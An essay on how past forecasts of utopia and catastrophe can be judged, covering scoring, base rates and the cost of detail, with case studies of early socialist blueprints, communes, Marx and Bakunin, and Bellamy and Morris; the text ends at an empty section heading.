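# Past predictions of technological utopia and apocalypse, and what they teach about forecasting transformative change

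## What a forecast of transformation claims, and how it can be judged

Predictions of technological utopia and apocalypse describe a future in which a machine, a weapon or a revolution remakes society. People have written them in great detail for two centuries. Socialists described daily life under common ownership, economists promised a working week of a few hours, air strategists expected bombers to end civilisation, biologists announced famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and computer scientists set dates for machines that think. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so readers can now compare the predictions with what happened.

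Forecasts vary a good deal in accuracy. In 1966 *Time* magazine expected only 10% of the population to be working by 2000, according to *What we got wrong*, a European Union Institute for Security Studies review of failed predictions. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020).

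The comparison is uneven because Russell and Norvig looked two years ahead while *Time* looked thirty-four, and because chess players have a numerical rating that everyone accepts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that the rating explains much of the chess prediction's success. Most other forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) were about something like general machine intelligence, which has no agreed measure. The two predictions also differ in kind, since Russell and Norvig predicted what a program would do at a chessboard and *Time* predicted how a whole population would live.

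### Four claims in one vision

A vision of the future usually combines four claims: what a technology will be able to do (a capability forecast), when it will be able to do it, what people, economies and states will do as a result (a consequence forecast), and whether all this is good. Any of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right.

The *Time* article expected drugs that regulate mood to be widely available by 2000, and it pictured a husband or wife buying "anti-grouch pills" at the corner drugstore and slipping them into a bad-tempered spouse's coffee. EUISS lists the whole passage among the predictions that turned out wrong, which seems too hasty. Doctors were prescribing antidepressants to millions of people well before 2000, so the forecast was fairly accurate about the capability and its date. It was wrong about the domestic scene, since patients needed a prescription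 and generally knew what they were taking. The article also treated the result as good, a household convenience, but most readers would now call it drugging someone without consent.

EUISS argues that it is harder to foresee how people will respond to a technology than to foresee the technology itself. Concorde flew faster than sound but never made enough money, while text messaging began as a minor feature and was an instant success. These examples are hand-picked, and others in the same essay point the opposite way. In 2005, for instance, British Telecom's futurologists expected science to bring back extinct species by 2010, which was an error about capability. The EUISS claim is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing on more detailed cases.

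No event can settle the claim about value. Two people may agree that machines will leave nine-tenths of the population without jobs but disagree about whether that would be good.

### Forecast, scenario, blueprint and warning

Authors also make different kinds of claims when they describe a future, and it is easy to fault a text for a claim its author never made.

A forecast asserts that something will happen, or gives a probability that it will. The test is the event itself.

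A scenario is one detailed path that the future might take, which its author offers as an illustration and not necessarily as the most likely outcome. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), which classifies predictions about AI, treats scenarios as conditional claims. For example, if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. Nobody can refute that claim until the condition is met, but a critic can ask whether each step would really follow from the last and whether the scenario showed readers a possibility they had missed. If the author adds that events will probably go roughly this way, the scenario becomes a forecast and must also be judged as one.

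A blueprint describes in detail the institutions of a society that the author wants. It should be judged by whether those institutions would do what the author promises with real people in them, and the best evidence comes from attempts to build them. A blueprint is not refuted just because society develops differently. Armstrong and colleagues have a similar category, the plan, which claims that whoever carries it out will reach the goal. Every blueprint therefore contains a consequence forecast, often unstated, about how people will behave under the new rules.

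Warnings are hard to judge because a warning says that harm will come unless people change course, and its author hopes to be wrong. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* explains that in 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-defeating prediction, which proves false because making it public changes the course of events. A warning defeats itself in this way when it prompts people to prevent the harm. Merton later described the reverse, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads to behaviour that makes it true. His example, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), was a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly think the bank is failing withdraw their money and bring it down.

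EUISS counts several self-defeating forecasts as successes. Technicians repaired computers before date errors could crash them on 1 January 2000, and governments banned chlorofluorocarbons in 1987 after warnings about the ozone layer. But anyone who predicted a catastrophe that didn't happen can claim the same credit. To justify that claim, a forecaster's defenders have to show that the danger was real, that people acted because of the warning, and that their action was enough to avert the harm. Econlib says that twentieth-century warnings of mass starvation from population growth helped to spur advances in farming. They may have, but farmers also respond to high prices, whether or not they have heard any warnings. Advances made for that reason would be adaptation, which is a change in prices, technique, behaviour or policy that alters the trend the forecaster extended.

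The same text can work well as one of these kinds of claim and badly as another. Steve Omohundro argued in a paper that advanced AI systems would develop certain dangerous drives. Armstrong and colleagues examined the paper and concluded that it works much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

### Scoring a forecast

Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to decide under a stated rule whether it came true. This step, called resolution, is harder than it sounds. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to establish how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but learned little from the old ones. Some were clear, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. A 1967 forecast that the United States would have about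 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000 looks just as exact, but the checkers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only from age 15.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of a hundred events, about eighty of them should happen. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) compared 85 rain forecasts at the United States Weather Bureau with what followed. When the forecast probability of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasts were still informative, since rain was much rarer when the stated probability was low, but the highest probabilities were far too high.

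Brier also proposed the score that now has his name. In the version that most people use today, and that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and that number:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better. Over many forecasts one takes the average, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for complete certainty in the wrong direction. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so gives exactly double: 0.08 and 1.28 in the example.)

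Because the errors are squared, a forecaster's best strategy is to state the probability they believe. Suppose that events of some type happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16. One who rounds up to certainty will average 0.20, because each miss scores a full point, and one who says 60% will also average 0.20. Brier remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is fooling nobody but himself.

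Hardly any of the older predictions of utopia or catastrophe came with a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. Muehlhauser notes that a forecaster who is right half the time should be judged differently if he claimed 50% confidence than if he claimed 90%. Words such as "likely" can't replace the missing probabilities, because people use them for very different degrees of belief. Some researchers have tried to infer probabilities from the wording of old texts, but Muehlhauser would want this method better tested before relying on it.

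### Base rates and reference classes

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Anyone can predict that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. A score therefore needs a benchmark, and the usual one is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In one of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19, because they distinguished days when rain was more likely from days when it was less likely.

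The reference class for a forecast of rain is fairly obvious, but for a forecast of social transformation it is the main thing in dispute. A claim that machines will soon do most human work belongs with earlier alarms about automation, which gives it a low base rate. It also belongs with the arrival of agriculture and steam power, which changed how most people lived, and this gives it a higher one. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of reasoning from grouped cases the outside view. They cite evidence that it improves accuracy in at least some fields, but complain that people who use it rarely explain why their cases belong together.

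One suggested test of a claimed historical pattern is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would survive. The economist Robin Hanson has projected the next great revolution from the timing of earlier ones, including farming and industry. But if Europe had lacked large coal reserves, industry might have come much later, and the same reasoning would give a different date. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seems more likely to pass this test, because it is hard to think of a small change in events that would have broken it.

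Base rates are also unreliable when they are close to zero. If twenty comparable predictions have all failed, the raw rate is zero, but that doesn't mean the twenty-first cannot succeed. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a rate of 1 in 22, or about 5%. Survivorship further distorts the base rate for dangers that would leave no one alive to record them. The base rate is still a useful starting point, but anyone who departs from it should explain why.

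### What detail costs

The most memorable visions are detailed, and each added detail makes the whole less probable. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty steps it is about 12%. The results are the same for dependent steps if each has a 90% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened. Dependence makes the whole story much more likely only if the early steps make the later ones close to certain.

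Readers tend to find a forecast more likely when it includes more detail, though added detail cannot raise its probability. In July 1982, psychologists questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, though every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a rupture that the first group had overlooked, but the two estimates cannot both be right. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the point to futurists and asks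 how many details they attach to their amazing predictions.

Critics of elaborate scenarios sometimes forget that this arithmetic applies only to the particular path described. Ten steps at 90% each leave a 65% chance that something goes differently, but many other paths may lead to the same outcome, and the probability of that outcome is the sum over all of them. A forecast of war, for example, can be right even if the war begins in a different place and over a different quarrel. So a long scenario is unlikely to happen as described, but that doesn't show that its conclusion is unlikely.

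### Reading old predictions fairly

Vague wording is the most common obstacle to judging a forecast. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was for "high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean programs that pass IQ tests or programs that win at chess. EUISS criticizes other forecasts for vagueness, but its own forecast that translation will always require a human translator is also vague. People now read machine translations every day that no translator has worked on, but a defender could still say that good translations require one.

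Armstrong and colleagues recommend restating such claims in the most reasonable form that evidence could refute. It is tempting to exaggerate the claims of people one dislikes until they sound absurd, and to weaken the claims of one's friends until they are hard to refute. An honest restatement is usually weaker than the original claim seemed, and more likely to be true.

Hindsight is a subtler problem, because people who know the outcome find it hard to believe that anyone could reasonably have expected another. The remedy is to read the prediction as it was first stated, without its author's later clarifications, and ask how a sensible person would have judged it at the time. Armstrong and colleagues did this with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop that founded AI research. The leading experts wrote it, and they had broken the problem into parts, but their optimism proved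 wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, came much closer a decade later. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth forecast had nevertheless looked more reliable by every reasonable measure. A fair account therefore has to judge a forecast's reasoning separately from its accuracy.

The predictions people remember are also a biased sample, because people repeat the brilliant hits and the ridiculous blunders and forget the enormous number of dull predictions in between. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting, on either side, consist of a few anecdotes that suit the author. Pairing *Time* with the chess forecast has the same defect. Scoring every item on a list of futurists' predictions removes part of the bias.

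The cases in the following sections have this problem too. They include both hopes and fears, and each is detailed enough to compare with events, was influential in its time, and is old enough that at least some of what it predicted should have happened by now. Cases chosen this way are not a random sample. Nobody knows how many forgotten pamphlets got the future right or wrong, so a success rate computed from eight well-known groups of predictions would mean very little. The cases are more useful for finding the step at which each argument failed or held up, and for seeing whether the same step fails in arguments that otherwise have nothing in common.

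## Socialist blueprints of the early nineteenth century, and why Marx refused to draw one

The writers whom Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels called utopian socialists drew up unusually detailed blueprints for society. The founders were Charles Fourier (1772–1837), a French commercial clerk; Robert Owen (1771–1858), who managed the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland; and Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825), a French aristocrat. Étienne Cabet (1788–1856), a French lawyer and politician, came later. Paden (2002), in *Marx's Critique of Utopian Socialists*, points out that these writers contradicted one another on many questions and had little sympathy for each other's work. But they agreed that society should be reorganised around cooperation, that a science of society could show how, and that small model communities would help prove the plan sound. Saint-Simon, Fourier and Owen even compared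 their work with Newton's.

Fourier wrote hour-by-hour schedules for the working days of two representative members of his future community, Lucas and Mondor, at different times of the year. Owen set out procedures for divorce, including cooling-off periods. Saint-Simon drafted the membership rules of a maritime council that would control the naval budget. The political theorist David Leopold collects these examples in *On Marxian Utopophobia* (2016) and reckons that each author's work contains hundreds more. Cabet presented his plan in a novel, *Voyage en Icarie* (1840), about a country where the state supplies everyone with approved types of food, clothing and furniture.

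Fourier's ideal community, the phalanx, would have 1,620 members, because he counted 810 types of human character and wanted two people of each. The main breakfast would be at about five in the morning, with an earlier sitting for people who started work sooner and a later one for late risers. Fourier also described what members would find at breakfast, including distinguished travellers, the night's dispatches and news of plays at neighbouring phalanxes.

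Some of this is decoration, but the timetable rests on a claim about psychology. Fourier held that nobody can stay enthusiastic about farm or factory work for more than an hour and a half or two hours, so he had members change jobs about eight times a day. They would also work in bands of friends and take dividends instead of wages. He expected work on these terms to attract people strongly. This was a bold consequence forecast, since it implied that people would gladly do a society's necessary work if it were organised this way.

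Fourier and Owen disagreed about how closely a builder had to follow the plan. In a later chapter, *Marx, Engels, and Some (Non-Foundational) Arguments against Utopian Socialism*, Leopold notes that Owen expected experience to bring improvements that nobody could yet predict. Fourier thought a trial community would certainly fail if it left out his preferred kind of covered walkway between the communal buildings. This strictness makes his blueprint almost impossible to refute, because no real settlement would match it in every detail and a disciple could blame any failure on the differences.

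### The communities people built

Owen had the easiest start because he bought a ready-built town. In 1825 he acquired it from the Harmony Society, a German religious commune that had farmed and manufactured there in Indiana for ten years and was moving to Pennsylvania. He renamed it New Harmony, and some 800 to 1,000 people soon moved in. Owen accepted almost anyone, and the town had too few farmers and skilled craftsmen. He was away for much of the first year. The residents adopted one constitution after another and split into separate communities. By 1827 Owen had lost a large part of his fortune and given up. The Harmony Society survived in Pennsylvania until the early twentieth century.

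Fourier died before the main wave of phalanxes. His followers and former followers founded more than forty settlements around the world, about thirty of them in the United States. Most of the American ones closed within a few years because of debt, poor land and quarrels. Brook Farm in Massachusetts, which had begun as a community of writers and reformers, adopted Fourier's system in 1844, lost its unfinished main building to a fire in 1846 and closed the next year. The North American Phalanx in New Jersey did much better and lasted from 1843 to the mid-1850s. But it never had more than about a tenth of the members Fourier prescribed, so a strict Fourierist could say that nobody had tried the plan.

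Cabet's followers sent an advance party to Texas in 1848, but the settlement failed because of illness and bad land. In 1849 they moved to Nauvoo, an Illinois town that the Mormons had recently left, and the colony grew to several hundred people. It then split over how much power Cabet should have, even though he had described its future government at length. The majority expelled him in 1856, and he died in St. Louis a few days after arriving. Other Icarians carried on in Iowa until 1898, despite a further split. Fifty years is a long time for a commune to last, and the Icarian colonies are the best evidence in this group that a secular blueprint could hold people together.

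Paden remarks that the builders meant to prove their ideal society possible and desirable, and that the failures seemed to prove the opposite. The failures did not prove this, because a few hundred people, short of capital and free to return to the market economy around them, are a poor test of how a whole society would work. But the utopian socialists chose this test themselves. They would have counted a successful phalanx as strong evidence for the plan, so they had to count thirty closures as at least some evidence against it.

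### How long communes last

The evidence against the plans would be weaker if nearly all communes failed quickly, whatever their members believed. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 religious and secular communes in the nineteenth-century United States. In any commune, members share the product whether or not they do their part of the work. Sosis reasoned that if religious practice makes people more loyal to one another, religious communes should handle this problem better and last longer. *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* (Sosis and Alcorta, 2003) reports that in every year of their existence religious communes were "about four times more likely to survive" than secular ones.

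Taken literally, that cannot be right, because a secular commune with an 80% chance of surviving the year leaves no room for anything four times likelier. The figure behind the phrase is an odds ratio of 0.255, which makes sense as a comparison of the odds of dissolving. Suppose that a secular commune has a 20% chance of dissolving in a given year. Its odds of dissolving are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The odds for a religious commune are then 0.25 × 0.255, or about 0.064, which is a chance of about 6%. Over ten years the difference becomes very large:

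- secular: 0.80^10, so about 11% survive
- religious: 0.94^10, so about 54% survive

*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) reports an older count of 143 American communes from 1776 to 1900, in which 17% of the secular ones and 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years. If the yearly risk of dissolving stayed constant, those percentages imply an odds ratio of about 0.24, almost the same as Sosis's. The two samples must have many communes in common, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

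Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, then asked whether strict rules explained the difference. They studied 83 of the nineteenth-century communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, and counted how many of 22 kinds of sacrifice each one demanded, such as giving up alcohol, meat, jewellery, private belongings or marriage. Religious communes demanded seven on average and secular communes three. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices lasted longer, but the number of demands made no detectable difference among secular ones.

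This suggests that rules alone do not produce loyalty, which is discouraging for anyone drawing a secular blueprint. But the finding is only a correlation, since nobody assigned rules to communes at random. Unusually devoted people may accept harsh rules and also stay together for other reasons.

Bader and colleagues also have contrary evidence, from 454 American communes they followed from 1995 to 2000. Religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they controlled for other features. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive. They argue that most earlier researchers had compared religious and secular groups without such controls. That is a fair criticism, but their own sample is very different from Sosis's. It came from a directory in which groups chose to be listed, and it included households as loose as vegetarians sharing a city loft.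 It left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Protestant group that holds property in common, though these are among the most durable religious communes. The study also measured survival over only five years. Religion may have mattered much more to farming settlements in the 1840s than to shared houses in the 1990s.

According to Bader and colleagues, the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argue that members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so hardship in this life does not show that the promise was false. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now, and they can check that promise by comparing their meals and disputes with life outside. On this account, Owen's settlers left New Harmony partly because they could test his forecast.

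### The case against blueprints

Marx and Engels usually criticized the utopians for thinking that socialists needed plans at all, rather than for drawing bad ones. Marx declined to write recipes, as he put it, for the cook-shops of the future. Engels held that a socialist could say, for example, that the future society must overcome the opposition between town and country, but that anyone who prescribed how was making a utopia. At times he thought it safe to discuss only what would disappear.

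The best-known exception is a passage in *The German Ideology* in which people hunt in the morning and fish in the afternoon. Leopold doubts that Marx and Engels meant it as a serious description, because all the work in it is rural and the day ends with a kind of philosophical criticism that they despised. Even if they did mean it seriously, the passage is only a few lines long and far less detailed than Fourier's timetables.

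Many of Marx and Engels's other objections to the utopians do not count against blueprints. For instance, they accused the utopians of treating workers as a suffering mass whom others had to rescue, but a socialist can believe that workers will free themselves and still want a detailed plan. Cabet came close to holding both views. Leopold finds three arguments in Marx and Engels that would count against any blueprint: that blueprints are undemocratic, impossible and unnecessary.

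The democratic argument is that a detailed plan restricts the freedom of later generations to decide how they want to live. Engels refused on these grounds to describe future relations between the sexes, because the people concerned would not "care a damn" about his opinion. Leopold suspects that commentators like this argument more than Marx and Engels did, and he answers it by comparing a plan to a guidebook. A reader who hates heights can ignore a guidebook's advice that every visitor to Paris should go up the Eiffel Tower. People are likewise free to reject a plan, and if it persuades them to act on it, they have still decided for themselves.

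Leopold is right about a plan that exists only in a book, but once a party has adopted a plan as doctrine, dissenters are in a much worse position than the tourist in Paris. He accepts that democratic concerns should shape what a plan contains and how people treat it, and the objection is probably best directed at those two things. Understood this way, it gives good reason to object to Fourier's insistence on every detail, but much less reason to object to Owen.

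### The letter to Domela Nieuwenhuis

In 1881 Marx gave his clearest argument that a blueprint was impossible. The Dutch socialist Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis had told him of a proposal that a coming socialist congress in Zurich discuss which political and economic laws socialists should pass once they held power. Marx replied on 22 February, in a letter printed in the *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1881*, that the question was a mistake, because what a government has to do at any moment depends entirely on the conditions of that moment, which nobody could know yet. He compared the question to an equation whose terms do not contain what is needed to solve it.

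Marx's example was the French Revolution. The general demands of the French middle class were well known before 1789, just as the immediate demands of workers were much the same in every capitalist country in 1881. But he wrote that no eighteenth-century Frenchman had "the faintest idea" how the middle class's demands would be met. He thought any programme for a future revolution would inevitably be fantasy, and that drawing one up would distract the movement from its present struggle.

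Leopold sets the argument out in steps:

1. A plan is useful only if it helps people to build the ideal society.
2. It can help them only if it is accurate.
3. It is accurate only if it predicts all the relevant circumstances that will determine what that society is like.
4. Nobody can predict all of these, because societies are complex and subject to chance, and human beings are not omniscient.
5. Therefore plans for an ideal society are useless.

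He accepts that nobody can draw a completely accurate plan, but he disputes step 2. People plan their lives fifteen years ahead, knowing that a chance job offer, a death in the family or a change in their own convictions will upset some of their plans. They would be foolish to stop planning for that reason. A life plan is partly a prediction, but it also helps a person bring about a certain future, and it can do so even if events diverge from it.

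As the previous section showed, a prediction with twenty steps, each 90% likely, will probably fail somewhere. A plan with twenty parts, each 90% likely to suit the circumstances when the time comes, is much less fragile. On average eighteen parts will suit, and people who are free to replace the other two lose little. Fourier's plan was as fragile as a prediction because it needed every part to work, and he thought that even one missing walkway would ruin a community.

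Leopold also rejects step 1, because people use utopias for purposes other than building a society. A picture of a better society can help readers see what is wrong with their own and keep up their courage. The hero of William Morris's utopian novel *News from Nowhere* (1890) is a tired activist who longs to see a single day of the socialist future. He wants a reason to continue, and even an inaccurate picture could give him one.

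The comparison with 1789 is also weaker than Marx supposed. Nobody foresaw the course of the Revolution, but its leaders used an institutional idea that was forty years old. Montesquieu published his account of the separation of powers in 1748, with no notion of the circumstances in which the revolutionaries would need it. The Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, in August 1789, said that a society without such a separation has no constitution.

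Marx's own letter contains a similar case. He wrote that the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city for two months in 1871, could have broken the resistance of its enemies at Versailles just by taking over the Bank of France. He may have been wrong, but by his account the failure to do so greatly harmed the Commune. Socialists could have discussed before 1871 what a revolutionary government should do about the central bank.

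Leopold's comparison with a life plan has a limit, though. Someone who changes her mind about a career has only herself to convince, but a society halfway through a plan includes people who have gained from it and officials whose posts depend on it. They will resist a change even when the plan is plainly failing. An inaccurate social plan is useful only if people can still correct it, so a good blueprint has to say how. Owen saw part of this, since he expected later improvements.

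### History as the designer

Marx left the future society undescribed because he thought its design would emerge from history. In his theory, a new form of society grows up inside the old one, and he saw producers' cooperatives as the "first sprouts" of socialism within capitalism. He often described the old society as pregnant with the new and the workers as midwives, who help deliver the child but don't design it. He thought people would have to act to bring socialism about, but that trying to invent its basic structure was unnecessary and a waste of time.

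Leopold stresses how strong this claim is. Marx held that the finished solution emerges by itself. He could have held the weaker view that history provides the ingredients and leaves people to work out the recipe, which would have left socialist planners plenty to do. His view is a forecast, and a stronger one than most of those in the blueprints. Marx was predicting that capitalism would end, that a more productive society free of exploitation would follow, and that satisfactory institutions would be available when people needed them, without anyone having set out to design them.

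Marx made a forecast in the same letter in which he told the Dutch socialists that they could not know the future. He wrote that the decay of the existing order, the growing anger of the masses and the rapid development of production were together a "sufficient guarantee" that a real workers' revolution would find the conditions for its next steps in place, though these would not be idyllic. He added that a socialist government comes to power only when a country has developed far enough for it to intimidate the bourgeoisie and gain time. He called this scientific insight but attached no date or probability to it.

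Marx could consistently predict a new form of society while declining to describe it, just as a midwife can be sure that a child will be born without knowing what it will look like. But a midwife is confident because she has seen many births. Marx had at most a handful of earlier transitions between forms of society to draw on, and only the change from feudalism to capitalism was recent. He could infer little about the next transition from so few cases. Even if the pattern held, it showed only that the later society was more productive, which gave him no reason to expect that the next one would also be just.

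Leopold also objects that Marx and Engels never described a mechanism that would produce good socialist institutions without anyone intending them, comparable to the process biologists can study in a baby's development. He adds that capitalist countries have changed enormously since Marx and Engels died, with no sign that such institutions are forming by themselves. Leopold only sketches this historical point and says that a proper argument would take much longer. A defender could also reply that the time has not yet come, which is always possible when a forecast has no date.

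The missing mechanism is the more serious of the two objections, because a reader could have raised it in 1881 without knowing anything about the next century. Fourier at least explained why he thought his phalanx would work. His psychology was dubious, but anyone could test it by changing jobs every two hours and seeing whether people liked it.

Refusing to plan can also do harm if the forecast is wrong. Leopold calls it dangerous to urge people to transform society while telling them not to spend time on what should replace it. He thinks it plausible that this neglect of design contributed to some of the disasters of the twentieth century, though he notes that people more often blame the utopianism of Marx and Engels. He doesn't try to prove the link, and it would be hard to prove because we can't see how the same revolutions would have gone with better-prepared parties. Having a blueprint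 doesn't guarantee success either, since Cabet's colonists had one and still ended up expelling him.

The case for discussing institutions early is more modest. If socialists debate who will control the police, or how people can remove a bad government, while still in opposition, they may discover disagreements when the worst result is a split in the party. If they wait until they are in office, whoever controls the police can impose an answer. Marx told Nieuwenhuis that congresses which did not deal with the immediate conditions of a particular country were "not merely useless but harmful". Thirty-six years later, a party that claimed to follow him took power in Russia and had to work out most of its institutions while governing.

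## Forecasts of life after the revolution, from Bakunin to Lenin

Mikhail Bakunin (1814–1876), a Russian nobleman who became the best-known anarchist of his time, made one of the bleakest forecasts of life under a workers' government. He disliked blueprints for a future society as much as his rival Marx did. The two competed for influence in the International Workingmen's Association, a federation of labour groups, until 1872, when Marx mobilised enough delegates to expel Bakunin. Gouldner (1982), in *Marx's Last Battle*, thinks that doctrinal differences fed the quarrel, which in turn sharpened their doctrines.

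In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), Bakunin predicted that a workers' state would become the rule of a small educated minority over everyone else. Marshall Shatz, in his introduction to an English edition, reports that 1,200 copies were printed in Switzerland, nearly all to be smuggled into Russia. Marx read the book in Russian, and between April 1874 and January 1875 he copied long extracts into a notebook and wrote his own remarks between them. These private notes, now known as the *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*, are rude and hurried. They were not published until 1926, and Bakunin died without a chance to answer them.

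### Bakunin's questions and Marx's answers

Bakunin asked whom the proletariat, the class of wage workers, would rule once it became the ruling class. He expected urban factory workers to rule the peasants, and victorious German workers to rule the Slavs. Marx answered that the workers would rule the capitalists, who would not disappear as soon as they lost power. He wrote that where peasants own their land, a workers' government must improve their lives at once so that they choose collective ownership voluntarily. It must not "hit the peasant over the head", for example by abolishing his property.

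This was sensible advice, but it didn't answer Bakunin's question about what such a government would actually do. Marx did give a motive for following the advice, since French peasants had already wrecked workers' revolutions. That motive would last only while the peasants were strong enough to bring the government down.

Bakunin asked whether all forty million Germans would be members of the government. Marx wrote "Certainly!", because everything would begin with the self-government of the local commune. But a few lines earlier he had asked whether a whole trade union sits on its own executive committee, which it plainly does not. The two replies are hard to reconcile. If a workers' state has to delegate as a union does, only some people will hold office, and Bakunin can ask what they will do with their power.

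Marxists said that the governing minority after the revolution would consist of workers. Bakunin replied that they would be former workers, who would look down on ordinary workers and represent only themselves. Marx wrote that a worker who enters government remains a worker, just as a factory owner who joins the town council remains a capitalist. But the factory owner keeps his factory and still lives off its profits. A worker who becomes a full-time official gives up his old job and depends on the office for his pay and prospects, so he has a strong reason to hold on to it.

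Marx's better example was the manager of a workers' cooperative factory, who gives orders without becoming a despot because the members can dismiss him or find jobs elsewhere. Marx expected public administration to become a business matter of this kind once classes had disappeared. But a state that owns every factory is the only employer and also commands the police, so workers would not automatically have either safeguard.

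Bakunin and Marx also disagreed about how long the dictatorship would last. Bakunin wrote that Marxists consoled themselves with the thought that it would be short, but he believed that a dictatorship can have no aim except to perpetuate itself. Marx replied that the workers' class rule could last only until they had destroyed the economic basis of classes, though he didn't say how long that would take.

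Bakunin reasoned from the incentives of office-holders, and he applied the same reasoning to every government. Marx regarded the state as an instrument by which one class rules another, so he concluded that a society without classes would have no state "in the present political sense". Part of that is true by definition, and it leaves open how many officials there would be and whether anyone could remove them. The factual disagreement was about whether people who controlled the land and factories without owning them would become a privileged class. Bakunin said they would because, as Gouldner explains, he thought differences in education would be enough to recreate class privilege after the rich had gone.

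Bakunin predicted that the leaders would set up a central state bank to control commerce, industry, agriculture and even science, and would divide the people into an industrial army and an agricultural army under state engineers. Some of this took no foresight, since Bakunin's editor Sam Dolgoff traces it to the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, which called for state control of credit and for industrial armies, especially in agriculture. Bakunin's own contribution was the claim that the engineers would become the new privileged class.

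Bakunin's argument also counts against his own plans. He wanted dedicated revolutionaries to organise the masses without directing them, but Shatz finds it unclear what would have stopped these people from dictating to everyone else. Shatz adds that Bakunin was himself too domineering to follow this principle strictly. Bakunin trusted new forms of social life to emerge spontaneously "from the depths of the popular soul", which explains no more than Marx's trust in history did.

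### Bellamy's army and Morris's holiday

Fifteen years later, the American novelist Edward Bellamy portrayed an industrial army as an ideal. In *Looking Backward* (1888), a rich Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the nation has become the only employer. Everyone serves in the industrial army from the age of 21 to 45, and everyone receives the same yearly credit on a card to spend at public stores. The administration fills unpleasant jobs by shortening the working day in those trades until enough people volunteer. Prices reflect the labour in each product, and an hour in a trade with a four-hour day counts twice as much as an hour in a trade with an eight-hour day.

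Bellamy thus kept a kind of labour market, with hours in place of wages. He thought far more about workers' incentives than Marx had in his notes, but much less about the incentives of the people in charge. Retired members of the army choose the president, because serving workers might vote for lax discipline. An able-bodied man who refuses to work goes into solitary confinement on bread and water until he agrees to work. Bellamy doesn't seem to have worried that an officer might use this power against someone he disliked.

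Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* is a blueprint for society, but he wrote in a postscript that he also meant it seriously as a forecast. He expected business trusts to keep merging until the nation peacefully took over the last one. American companies did merge on a huge scale around 1900, but the government later broke up several of the largest, and in 2000, when the novel is set, the United States still had millions of employers. Bellamy correctly predicted that people would pay by card.

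William Morris, the English designer and socialist, reviewed Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* in 1889 and disliked its treatment of work as a burden for society to share out and shorten. Morris thought people had to find pleasure in the work itself. In his own novel, *News from Nowhere*, the future English mend roads and bring in the hay as if they were on holiday, and some of them fear running short of work. They have no money, prisons or central government, and they use the Houses of Parliament to store manure. A neighbourhood meeting decides whether to replace a bridge.

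In his review of Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, Morris advised readers to treat any utopia as an expression of its author's temperament, and the advice applies fairly to his own *News from Nowhere*. Fourier had also expected people to work willingly if work were made attractive, and the phalanxes gave little evidence that they would. Morris was stronger as a critic. If people dislike their work and gain nothing extra by doing it, somebody has to make them do it, and in Bellamy's utopia that was the job of officers.

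### Richter's frontier guards

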